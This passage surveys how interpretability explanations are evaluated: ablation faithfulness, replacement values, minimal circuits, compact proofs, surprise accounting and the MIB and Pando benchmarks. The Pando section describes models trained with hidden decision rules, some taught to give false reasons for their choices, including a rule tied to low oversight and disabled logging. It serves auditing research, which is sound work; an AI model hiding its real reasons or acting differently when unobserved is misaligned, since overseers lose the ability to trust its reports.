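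A faithful explanation should match what the model does, including how strongly it prefers the right label. If the circuit leaves out components that reduce this preference, it overstates the preference and may give the right answer where the model makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues' names circuit had a similar fault: it answered correctly on most of the sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong. A recovery of 150% is as far from a match as one of 50%. The higher figure is better only for someone who wants to know which parts promote the behaviour, perhaps to strengthen it.

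Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. "More than sufficient" would be more accurate than "complete", because the omitted heads have a large effect. The test also left every earlier position in the prompt intact, including those where the model stores the labels, so it shows only that the named heads can read the stored labels. The paper's evidence about storage comes from other experiments.

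An average recovery of 100% can also be misleading. If a circuit recovers 50% on half of the sentences and 150% on the other half, the average is 100% even though the circuit doesn't match the intact network on any sentence. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the circuit's distance from the intact network on each input and then averaging the distances.

### The replacement value

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that the replacement value affects which explanation method scores best. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces an image's pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and records how quickly the classifier's score for the predicted class falls. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order.

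In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on whether the replacement value was zero, an average, random noise or a scrambled version of the image. A researcher could therefore favor a particular method by choosing the replacement value that ranks it highest.

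Picard and colleagues also prove that this happens even with linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, the methods with the best possible deletion scores are occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient × input and RISE, which covers random parts of the image. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the slope times the feature's value, whereas the average effect of the noise depends only on the slope. Han and colleagues had already found the same split in a trained network.

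Circuits are just as sensitive. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia language models the task of copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, and searched for circuits separately for common words, rare words and three other selections. To measure how the differences between these circuits affected accuracy, they started with the connections shared by all five selections and added those found for only one. The table shows by how many percentage points this raised accuracy on that selection.

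| Model | Value from another input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 30 | 40 | 13 |
| Pythia 410M | 45 | 36 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 76 | 14 | 0.4 |

The same kinds of connection appear essential or useless in the largest model, depending on the replacement value. When the replacement value was zero, accuracy in the larger models fell close to chance, and adding connections could do little to improve it.

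Yu and colleagues still prefer zeros, because a value from another input can retain traces of the original information. Using zeros, they found that well-known circuits performed little better than chance in isolation. That result is hard to interpret, since a circuit can fail either because it lacks an important part or because the zeros disrupt the parts it has.

Gao and Gao ran into the second problem when they replaced the omitted heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. The margin for labels such as "zorp" fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with the circuit kept, −0.83 with random heads kept and −0.82 with no heads kept. The replacement values were so far from the heads' usual outputs that the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from no circuit. Averages over similar prompts solved the problem, but only if the prompts used the same pair of labels. The first version of their test mixed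 two pairs by mistake, which shifted the results by as much as 1 in either direction.

A test can also favour methods that used the same replacement value as the test in their search. In MIB, circuits found with values from paired inputs scored higher than those found with averages, but the test also used paired inputs. A fair comparison should include at least one replacement value that none of the methods used.

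### States the network never met in training

A network's response to an unfamiliar state may reveal little about its normal operation. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's representation. About 80% of the insertion test's score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion test's score came from fairly familiar images.

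This also affects how to interpret their finding that insertion rankings were much more stable across replacement values than deletion rankings. Insertion starts with a very strange image, so it gives higher scores to methods that quickly restore something the network recognises. The stability is therefore not necessarily a reason to prefer insertion, because the rankings may be consistently measuring the wrong thing.

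Among the usual replacement values, those that removed more information also made images more unfamiliar. Replacing the deleted part with realistic content doesn't necessarily help. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it adds more snow, so the information the classifier relies on remains. They instead compute an image that produces zero activation just before the classifier's final layer. This image removed information more efficiently and stayed closer to the training data, but researchers have to compute a new one for each network.

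Another solution is to prepare the network for the test during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct text in which a special mask token hides some of the words. Replacing "keys" with this token therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. An ordinary language model has no such token. This solution doesn't extend to ablating arbitrary heads, and it can't help explain a model that someone else has already trained.

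### Connections or whole parts

A circuit may include only one of the hundreds of connections that leave an attention head. An edge-level test keeps that connection and ablates the rest. A source-level test keeps all of the head's outgoing connections because at least one of them belongs to the circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test at the level of whole components, so a circuit's score includes the effects of connections that the search rejected.

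Makou and colleagues measured the difference using the connections common to all five word selections. Across models, these connections had an accuracy of 12% to 62% in the edge-level test and 51% to 99% in the source-level test. The gap between the two tests was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit that seems almost perfect in a source-level test may therefore have low accuracy with only the connections it names.

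Very different circuits can also pass the edge-level test. Makou and colleagues searched for a circuit three times for each selection of words, using newly generated examples each time. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but the circuits worked equally well on each other's test data. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to less than 0.5%. A circuit can therefore be necessary as a whole even though many of its connections are replaceable, just as {A, D} and {B, D} both pass the removal test in the earlier example. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five selections accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

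The edge-level test matters most when comparing explanations from different traditions. A program slice or a circuit can identify individual connections, but a lesion map of attention heads can't, so a source-level test would miss this advantage of the more precise explanations.

### Detecting insertions but not removals

An attribution method can also do well when text is added to an input but badly when text is removed. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions to features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from GPT-2 small. They made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. One edit added a clause with a positive or negative opinion to a neutral sentence, and the other deleted the only positive or negative word from a sentence. They then checked whether the attributions identified the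 features whose activations had changed.

The score was the probability that a changed feature would rank above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for removals. The removals did affect the network's output. The balance between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction after 77% of removals and 70% of insertions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The test's design may be partly responsible, because they read the activations at the last word of each sentence. The added clauses came at the end of the sentence, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. Adding and deleting the same words in the same positions would distinguish the two explanations. The study covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

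The same experiments show why agreement between attribution methods can't replace these tests. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input each ranked the features for a small neural network trained to classify sentiment from them. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured sizes of the features' effects on GPT-2 small at only 0.20 to 0.28.

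## Measuring minimality

A sufficient explanation also has to be small to be useful. Researchers use "minimal" for several different properties, and a set of parts that is minimal in one sense can be much larger than necessary in another.

### Four kinds of minimal set

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four kinds of minimal circuit. Each definition assumes a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's. A set of parts that passes the test is

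- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one part whose deletion makes it fail
- locally minimal if deleting any single part makes it fail
- subset-minimal if deleting any part or group of parts makes it fail
- cardinally minimal if no set with fewer parts passes

Locally minimal means the same as 1-minimal in work on software.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with logic gates, but addition works too. Suppose a network adds the contributions of six parts: +3, +2, −2, +1, −1 and 0. The total is 3, and a set of parts passes the test only if its contributions also add up to 3.

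| Set | Strongest kind it meets | Why it fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and 0 | Quasi-minimal | Deleting the 0 changes nothing |
| +3, +2 and −2 | Locally minimal | Deleting +2 and −2 together changes nothing |
| +2 and +1 | Subset-minimal | +3 alone is a smaller set |
| +3 | Cardinally minimal | – |

A search that deletes one part at a time can delete the 0 from this network, but it then gets stuck with five parts, because removing any one of them changes the total. The five parts are locally minimal, although one part would be enough. Real networks may well contain such cancelling parts, since GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right answer on the names task.

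### Which methods achieve which kind

Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with the least computation. The researcher lists the parts in some order, deletes the first half of the list and tests the rest. The researcher then deletes more parts if the test passes, or restores some if it fails. The search ends where deleting the next part in the list makes the circuit fail. For the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests, but the circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary connections.

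A single pass that tests each part once usually gives a smaller circuit, but not necessarily a stronger guarantee of minimality. In the earlier example with contributions of +1.5, +3 and −4 to the decision margin, the pass kept +1.5 and +3. Either of these alone preserves the prediction, so the result isn't even quasi-minimal. Repeating the pass until no single part can be deleted without changing the prediction always gives a locally minimal circuit, as does delta debugging. In the worst case, each repeated pass deletes only one part, so 32,000 connections would need about 512 million tests.

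If the test is monotonic, so that adding parts to a passing set never makes it fail, a single pass produces a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that no smaller set inside it passes. Suppose that such a smaller set did pass. It would lack some part of the final circuit. When the search tried to delete that part, the remaining parts included the whole smaller set, so they would have passed too. The search would then have deleted the part, which contradicts its being in the final circuit.

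Ordinary ablation tests are often not monotonic, but Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic. This test requires the circuit to match the network for every input in a range, and for every replacement value the network could produce on inputs from that range or a wider one. The proof assumes that any mixture of activations from two inputs could have come from a single input in the wider range. Many networks will violate this assumption, because neurons in the same layer respond to the same input and can't vary independently.

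Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest possible circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal makes the whole network fail the test. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set, so the smallest circuit is the smallest set of parts that does this. In the earlier example, where head A or head B supplies the subject's number and head D chooses the verb, the smallest blocking sets are {D} and {A, B}, so the smallest circuits are {A, D} and {B, D}.

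Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons in a 34-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, which took thousands of tests for each of 50 images. Some circuits found in a single pass matched the bound, so no smaller circuit exists under a monotonic test. For one image, the search returned an empty circuit because the output stayed within the allowed distance even when every neuron was replaced. The researchers excluded this case, but it shows that a minimal circuit can be uninformative if the test is too lenient.

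Neither keeping the top k parts of a ranking nor learning masks, as in Edge Pruning, guarantees any of the four kinds of minimality. Researchers can run repeated passes on the result of every method in a comparison, so that all the circuits are at least locally minimal.

### What is hard to compute

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove how difficult such searches can become as networks grow. They study standalone MLPs, not whole transformers. The table shows their main results, first for matching the network on one input and then on every possible input.

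| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
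| Find at most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Confirm that removing any k neurons from a chosen group never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, so the task is usually feasible. For an NP-complete task, checking a proposed circuit is easy, because the researcher only has to run it. Finding one may require searching an enormous number of candidates, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. Even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. An NP-hard task is at least as difficult as an NP-complete one. For coNP tasks, a counterexample is easy to check, but ruling out every counterexample is hard. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete task, even checking one candidate is hard, because the circuit might fail on an input that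 nobody has tried.

In practice, researchers can translate an NP-complete task into a standard logic problem and use good existing solvers, but they can't do this for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete task. Adolfi and colleagues also think that the gap between the tasks for one input and for every input partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

Finding a nearly minimal circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false, no efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one. The search remains hard in shallow networks and when the requested circuit is small.

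Finding a quasi-minimal or locally minimal circuit for a single input is feasible, since each test is one run and the number of tests grows at most with the square of the network's size. Researchers can also check how robust a behaviour is to removals if they restrict the check to a small group of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. This would explain why the circuits ACDC finds can contain superfluous parts and vary so much between tasks and settings.

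All these results describe the worst case. A trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their results are a good reason to doubt any claim that a circuit in a large model is the smallest possible, unless the researchers also give a lower bound on its size.

### Proving that a circuit works over a range of inputs

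Hadad and colleagues also replace the usual test on a few examples with a proof. A circuit C is input-robust if

|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of the chosen examples

Here G is the whole network and δ is the largest difference allowed. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A program called a verifier then calculates how far apart the two outputs could be. As in the proofs for input features described earlier, it works with ranges of values instead of single numbers and splits the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide to give an answer.

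They ran a single pass on each of four small vision networks with this proof as the test, and another with an ordinary test on samples. Each circuit had to explain three images. In the digit network the parts were neurons, and in the other three they were filters, each of which detects one pattern across the image.

| Network | Parts | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Robust circuits from sampling | Average time for proof |
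|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (airport runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the proof-based search were robust, and they were only slightly larger than the ones sampling found in less than a second each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, which tested only the three original images. Testing slightly altered copies as well might have found more robust circuits, though it would not have guaranteed their robustness.

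The guarantee requires larger circuits as the range grows. When Hadad and colleagues made ε five times as large for the digits, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which is too many to explain much. Size also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. Sampling found circuits of about 5 neurons when they had to keep half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, but about 26 when every digit's score had to stay within 4 points of the original.

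In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the images fixed and let the replacement values vary over everything the network could produce on similar images. For the digits, the circuits proven faithful averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found by setting the other neurons to zero. Only 58% of the circuits found with zeros remained faithful across the whole range. The proven circuits are smaller partly because the replacement values come from images very similar to the original, so the replaced neurons still carry much of their usual information. Halving the width of the range reduced the average to 11 neurons.

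Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, so these methods remain limited to small networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees that cover a range of inputs to include attention heads in pretrained transformers. It finds that heads that look identical on a single input can behave very differently on nearby inputs. Its guarantees cover what a head does, but not whether a circuit is minimal.

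### Parts of different sizes

All four definitions count parts, but the counts aren't comparable across traditions because the parts differ greatly in size. 500 pixels are about 1% of a 224-by-224 photograph, while 15 attention heads are about a tenth of the heads in GPT-2 small. The percentages aren't comparable either, because a pixel is just part of the input, while a head performs a calculation with many thousands of weights. A program statement may set one variable or compute an entire layer. A count of ten sparse autoencoder features understates the size of the explanation, because each feature is a weighted combination of many neurons, and nobody can use the explanation without the autoencoder's weights.

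The MIB benchmark deals with some of these differences by converting every circuit into a weighted number of connections. Including a part counts as including all its outgoing connections. If the circuit includes only some of the part's neurons, each connection counts in proportion:

size = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u), summed over the circuit's connections u → v

In this formula, a neuron is one of the numbers that a part outputs. Suppose a head outputs 800 numbers and has 100 outgoing connections. The whole head has a size of 100, each connection has a size of 1, and each of its 800 neurons has a size of 100/800 = 0.125. Dividing a size by the number of connections in the network gives a percentage.

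Whether a circuit is built from connections or whole parts greatly affects which methods look best. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank either connections or whole parts. Circuits built from connections had an average distance of 0.03 from perfect recovery, compared with 0.24 for whole parts and 0.75 for random circuits. They attribute the poor result for whole parts to the many connections that each part brings with it.

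The formula can also be applied to input words, which have outgoing connections in the computation graph, and to slices made of operations from one run. It works less well for learned features. If an autoencoder turned the head's 800 numbers into 6,400 features, each feature would count only an eighth as much as one of the original numbers, even though describing it takes more information. A comparison that includes learned features should therefore report the autoencoder's size separately.

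A plot of faithfulness against weighted size lets readers compare methods without deciding whether any circuit is minimal. It shows, for example, how large each method's circuit has to be to reach 90% recovery. One method is clearly better than another if it recovers more at every size. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how large an explanation the reader can use. Mueller and colleagues regard such curves mainly as a way to compare methods, not as an absolute measure of minimality. The best possible curve for a real network is usually unknown, so a method can outperform all the others and still return circuits that are much too large.

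### The length of a proof

Even a weighted count ignores how well researchers understand the parts. A circuit that follows a simple rule can have as many connections as one that nobody can describe. Another measure is how much an explanation shortens a proof about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

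The attention head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving that a transformer's accuracy is at least a certain value. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
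| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on the way attention mixes information. If the transformer is right when all the smaller numbers are 5s, and also when they are all 9s, it is right for any mixture of 5s and 9s in the same places. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker because the attention rule is only approximately true.

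Gross and colleagues call such a proof a "pessimal ablation" because it has to allow for the most damaging replacement values in the unexplained parts. A more faithful explanation leaves less room for damage, so it should give a tighter guarantee at the same length. In their experiments, guarantees tended to be tighter for transformers whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, although this accounted for at most 41% of the variation.

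The method therefore gives each explanation two scores, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats as measures of accuracy and simplicity. A good explanation tightens the guarantee without lengthening the proof, or shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee. The scores also depend on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For example, the proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same understanding of the transformer and similar amounts of computation, but one guarantee is twice as high as the other.

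Unexplained remainders are a bigger obstacle. They may be tiny in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides by members of the same team, gives an example with four matrices that determine the head's attention. The largest relevant error was about 1.8 when the researchers multiplied the remainders out, but their bound rose to about 97 when they treated each matrix separately to save time. According to the slides, this growth is exponential in the number of layers.

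### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, helped fund this work but doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes heuristic explanations instead. These assume that the unexplained parts behave like random noise until someone points out a pattern, so their conclusions are best estimates that may change. For the transformers that pick the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from proofs.

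ARC scores an explanation by its total surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of seeing how a fair coin lands. They can therefore be added together, unlike the two scores for a proof. The first term rises with every fact the explanation specifies, and the second falls as the behaviour becomes more predictable.

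ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The output is true for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. An explanation that assigns probability p to a true output leaves a total surprise of 256 × log₂(1/p) bits.

| Explanation | p | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
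|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 0.75 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 0.78125 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates in the two halves are also swapped | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs true for three of the four combinations of two inputs, so the type of the final gate explains a lot and takes only one bit to describe. The pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits to describe and saves almost as many, so it is barely worth including by itself. The last row adds 7 bits, one for each pair of AND and OR gates, and removes all the remaining surprise. Together, these patterns make the bottom half always output the opposite of the top half. One of the two halves must therefore output true, so the final OR gate always outputs true.

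Counting parts would miss this improvement, since the full explanation involves every gate. Surprise accounting can also help researchers judge when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC chose the top half of the circuit at random and then made a negated copy of it, so there should be no deeper pattern to find. If a network has simply memorised some facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation, despite its length.

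Neither measure is routine for large models. Later researchers have produced useful compact proofs for networks trained on modular addition and other group operations, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck. AI systems that write formal proofs could remove this bottleneck, but they wouldn't stop worst-case errors from growing with each layer.

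Surprise accounting avoids that problem but requires someone to decide how many bits to assign to each fact. This is easy when a gate can only be AND or OR, but much harder for the role of an attention head. In the LessWrong discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an ARC researcher conceded that the accounting for many of its explanations was still "somewhat ambiguous or informal". ARC also needs a way to find the explanations automatically. According to *Low probability estimation*, ARC's researchers have since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director still describes building techniques to find mechanistic explanations as the core of ARC's agenda.

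## Tests where the right answer is known

A circuit can be sufficient, necessary and small without being the one the network uses, because other circuits may pass the same tests. To check whether a method finds the real mechanism, researchers need a system whose mechanism they already know. Jonas and Kording already knew how their microprocessor worked. With language models, researchers have to create something to check explanations against. They can build a mechanism into a network, train a network to follow a rule they choose, or measure outcomes that a good explanation should predict.

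| Answer key | What it can validate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit built into the network | Whether a method finds the right parts and connections | Whether the method works on networks that learned a task in their own way |
| A chosen rule trained into the network | Whether a method finds the inputs that matter and helps to predict decisions | How the network computes the rule, and whether natural behaviours are similar |
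| Measured effects of changes to an input or a network | Whether an explanation makes correct predictions | Whether an explanation with correct predictions describes the right steps |

### Circuits built into a network

A compiler such as Tracr can translate a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher then knows what every part does, but a compiled network can be much tidier than a trained one. For example, it has no backup heads unless the programmer writes them in, so a method that would miss such heads in a trained network may look better than it is when tested on a compiled one.

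Semi-synthetic networks are a compromise in which the circuit is known but the weights come from training. The researcher chooses a circuit and trains a network until its parts respond to interventions as the circuit's parts should. Mueller and colleagues trained one such network on the names task for their benchmark, MIB, taking the idea from an earlier collection called InterpBench. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. The table compares these scores with results for the same task in GPT-2 small, where the measure is the average distance from perfect recovery.

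| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, values from paired inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
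| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

(Information flow routes keep a connection if one part's output closely resembles the next part's input, without any intervention.)

Activation patching was the best method on GPT-2 small, but it scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. But too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the 0.28 remains puzzling.

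The two columns also use different measures, with the first scoring finding the chosen connections and the second scoring preserving the behaviour. Because the benchmark has only one semi-synthetic network, it's hard to tell whether the rankings differ because of the networks or the measures. Scoring recovery on that network as well would show which.

### MIB's results on natural models

The rest of MIB uses models that nobody designed to contain a particular circuit: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the names task, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the leaderboard scores it on private test data.

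In the circuit track, attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs had the best average results on both of MIB's measures. Its distance from perfect recovery ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. But on the harder science questions in Llama, plain attribution patching did slightly better, at 0.18 against 0.22.

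The other track tests whether a method can find where a network stores a given variable. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the network first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. The method has to find the part of an activation that holds the position, and its score is the success rate of interchange interventions on that part. The table gives averages across layers for Llama.

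| Method | Position of the answer, easier science questions | Whether to carry a one, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 74% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 69% | 47% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55% | 38% |
| Whole activation | 47% | 35% |

Distributed alignment search performed best throughout, which is unsurprising because only it used the hypothesis to construct its directions, while the other methods could only select from existing units. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which is the more informative result.

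The low scores for addition show the limits of this kind of answer key. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have a variable for carrying, or may store it in a form that these methods can't find. A low score would mean that the method failed if the variable had been built into the network, but with a natural model, the hypothesis could be wrong instead.

A competition later in 2025 added ten methods from four teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains in both tracks but "no clear winner" among the circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. On the names task in GPT-2 small, this raised the area under the recovery curve from 1.85 for MIB's leading method to 2.43, the best result on that measure. An area above 1 means the circuits outperform the network. Another team discarded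 connections whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits usually matched the network about as well as the best earlier ones or slightly better, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama their distance from the network was 0.45, against 0.14 for MIB's leading method. Most teams covered only some of the models and tasks, which makes an overall ranking difficult.

In the variable track, two extensions of distributed alignment search used non-linear functions. They raised the average score in Llama from 58% to 70% for a variable that represents a city's country. For carrying in addition, the one extension tested scored 53%, which is no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. They call for further checks before anyone treats the gain on the country variable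 as a discovery about the model.

### Pando and its planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow rules they had chosen. They trained Gemma-2 2B further on 100,000 examples of a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each example listed ten fields, such as colour, price and mileage, and a hidden decision tree used between one and four of them to determine the answer. In a scenario about policy violations, for instance, the answer might be "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time.

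Some models also learned to give the true reason after each decision. Others learned to give a false reason, based on fields that the rule doesn't use, and the rest received no training in explanation. There were 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree depths and these three explanation conditions, or 720 in all.

This design addresses what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a model will reveal its rule when someone asks, a tool that reads its activations may get credit for information that was available anyway. They prove a limit on what a tool can add for the best possible predictor:

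gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I)

Here I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the new input already provide. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The tool can't help if I is 0, and if I is 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

In the test, an agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. One language model, GPT-5.1, wrote a rule that seemed to fit, and another, GPT-4.1, used the rule to predict the decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows the average accuracy of these predictions.

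| Information besides the ten examples | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
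| None, but a vote over decision trees replaces the agent | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

(The logit lens converts activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce if they were the final ones.)

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool. In the other two settings, RelP worked best, and gradients were the only other tool that helped consistently. Without trained explanations, circuit tracing did worse than no tool. An ideal predictor could have ignored unhelpful output, so this result also depends on how well GPT-5.1 used what it received.

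The program in the last row makes the gains from RelP and gradients look less impressive. It had no access to the model's internals. It searched for decision trees that fit the ten examples and combined their votes on each new input. It came within a percentage point of gradients without trained explanations, and within 0.2 points of RelP when the explanations were false. The comparison favors the program because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree, and someone auditing a real model would not know that. But the result shows that the agent without a tool did not use all the useful information in the examples, so better reasoning could have achieved much of what the tools did.

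A second score, which measures how well the agent's rule names the right fields, gives stronger evidence for the tools. It combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without trained explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, gradients 73.6%, the vote 68.0%, no tool 61.6% and circuit tracing 60.2%. RelP beat no tool by 16.8 points on this score but by only 4.7 on accuracy, because predicting a decision also requires the thresholds. A tree that uses four fields has 15 decision points, and ten examples are too few to determine them all. For these trees, every method's accuracy was between 56% and 61%.

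To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into an importance score for each field. They used 80 models from the car scenario and its five fields that each have two possible values. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores they could explain by knowing which field was scored, and how much more by also knowing whether the rule used that field.

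| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

They conclude that gradients and RelP respond to how the model uses a field, while most other tools respond mainly to the field's value. A car's colour, for example, can be easy to read from the activations even if the model ignores it when deciding. The same problem limits decoding in neuroscience. The sparse autoencoder features in the last row showed neither pattern.

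The explanation is convincing for the tools in the table, but the analysis didn't include circuit tracing. Circuit tracing may have done poorly because its transcoders came from a public collection made for the original Gemma models, and they may have lacked features for a rule the model learned later. The same goes for the sparse autoencoders.

Pando's answer key also suits input attribution better than circuit analysis. It lists the fields that matter, which is what input attribution identifies, but it can't be used to score a description of steps inside the network. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as decision trees, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a method had found the mechanism.

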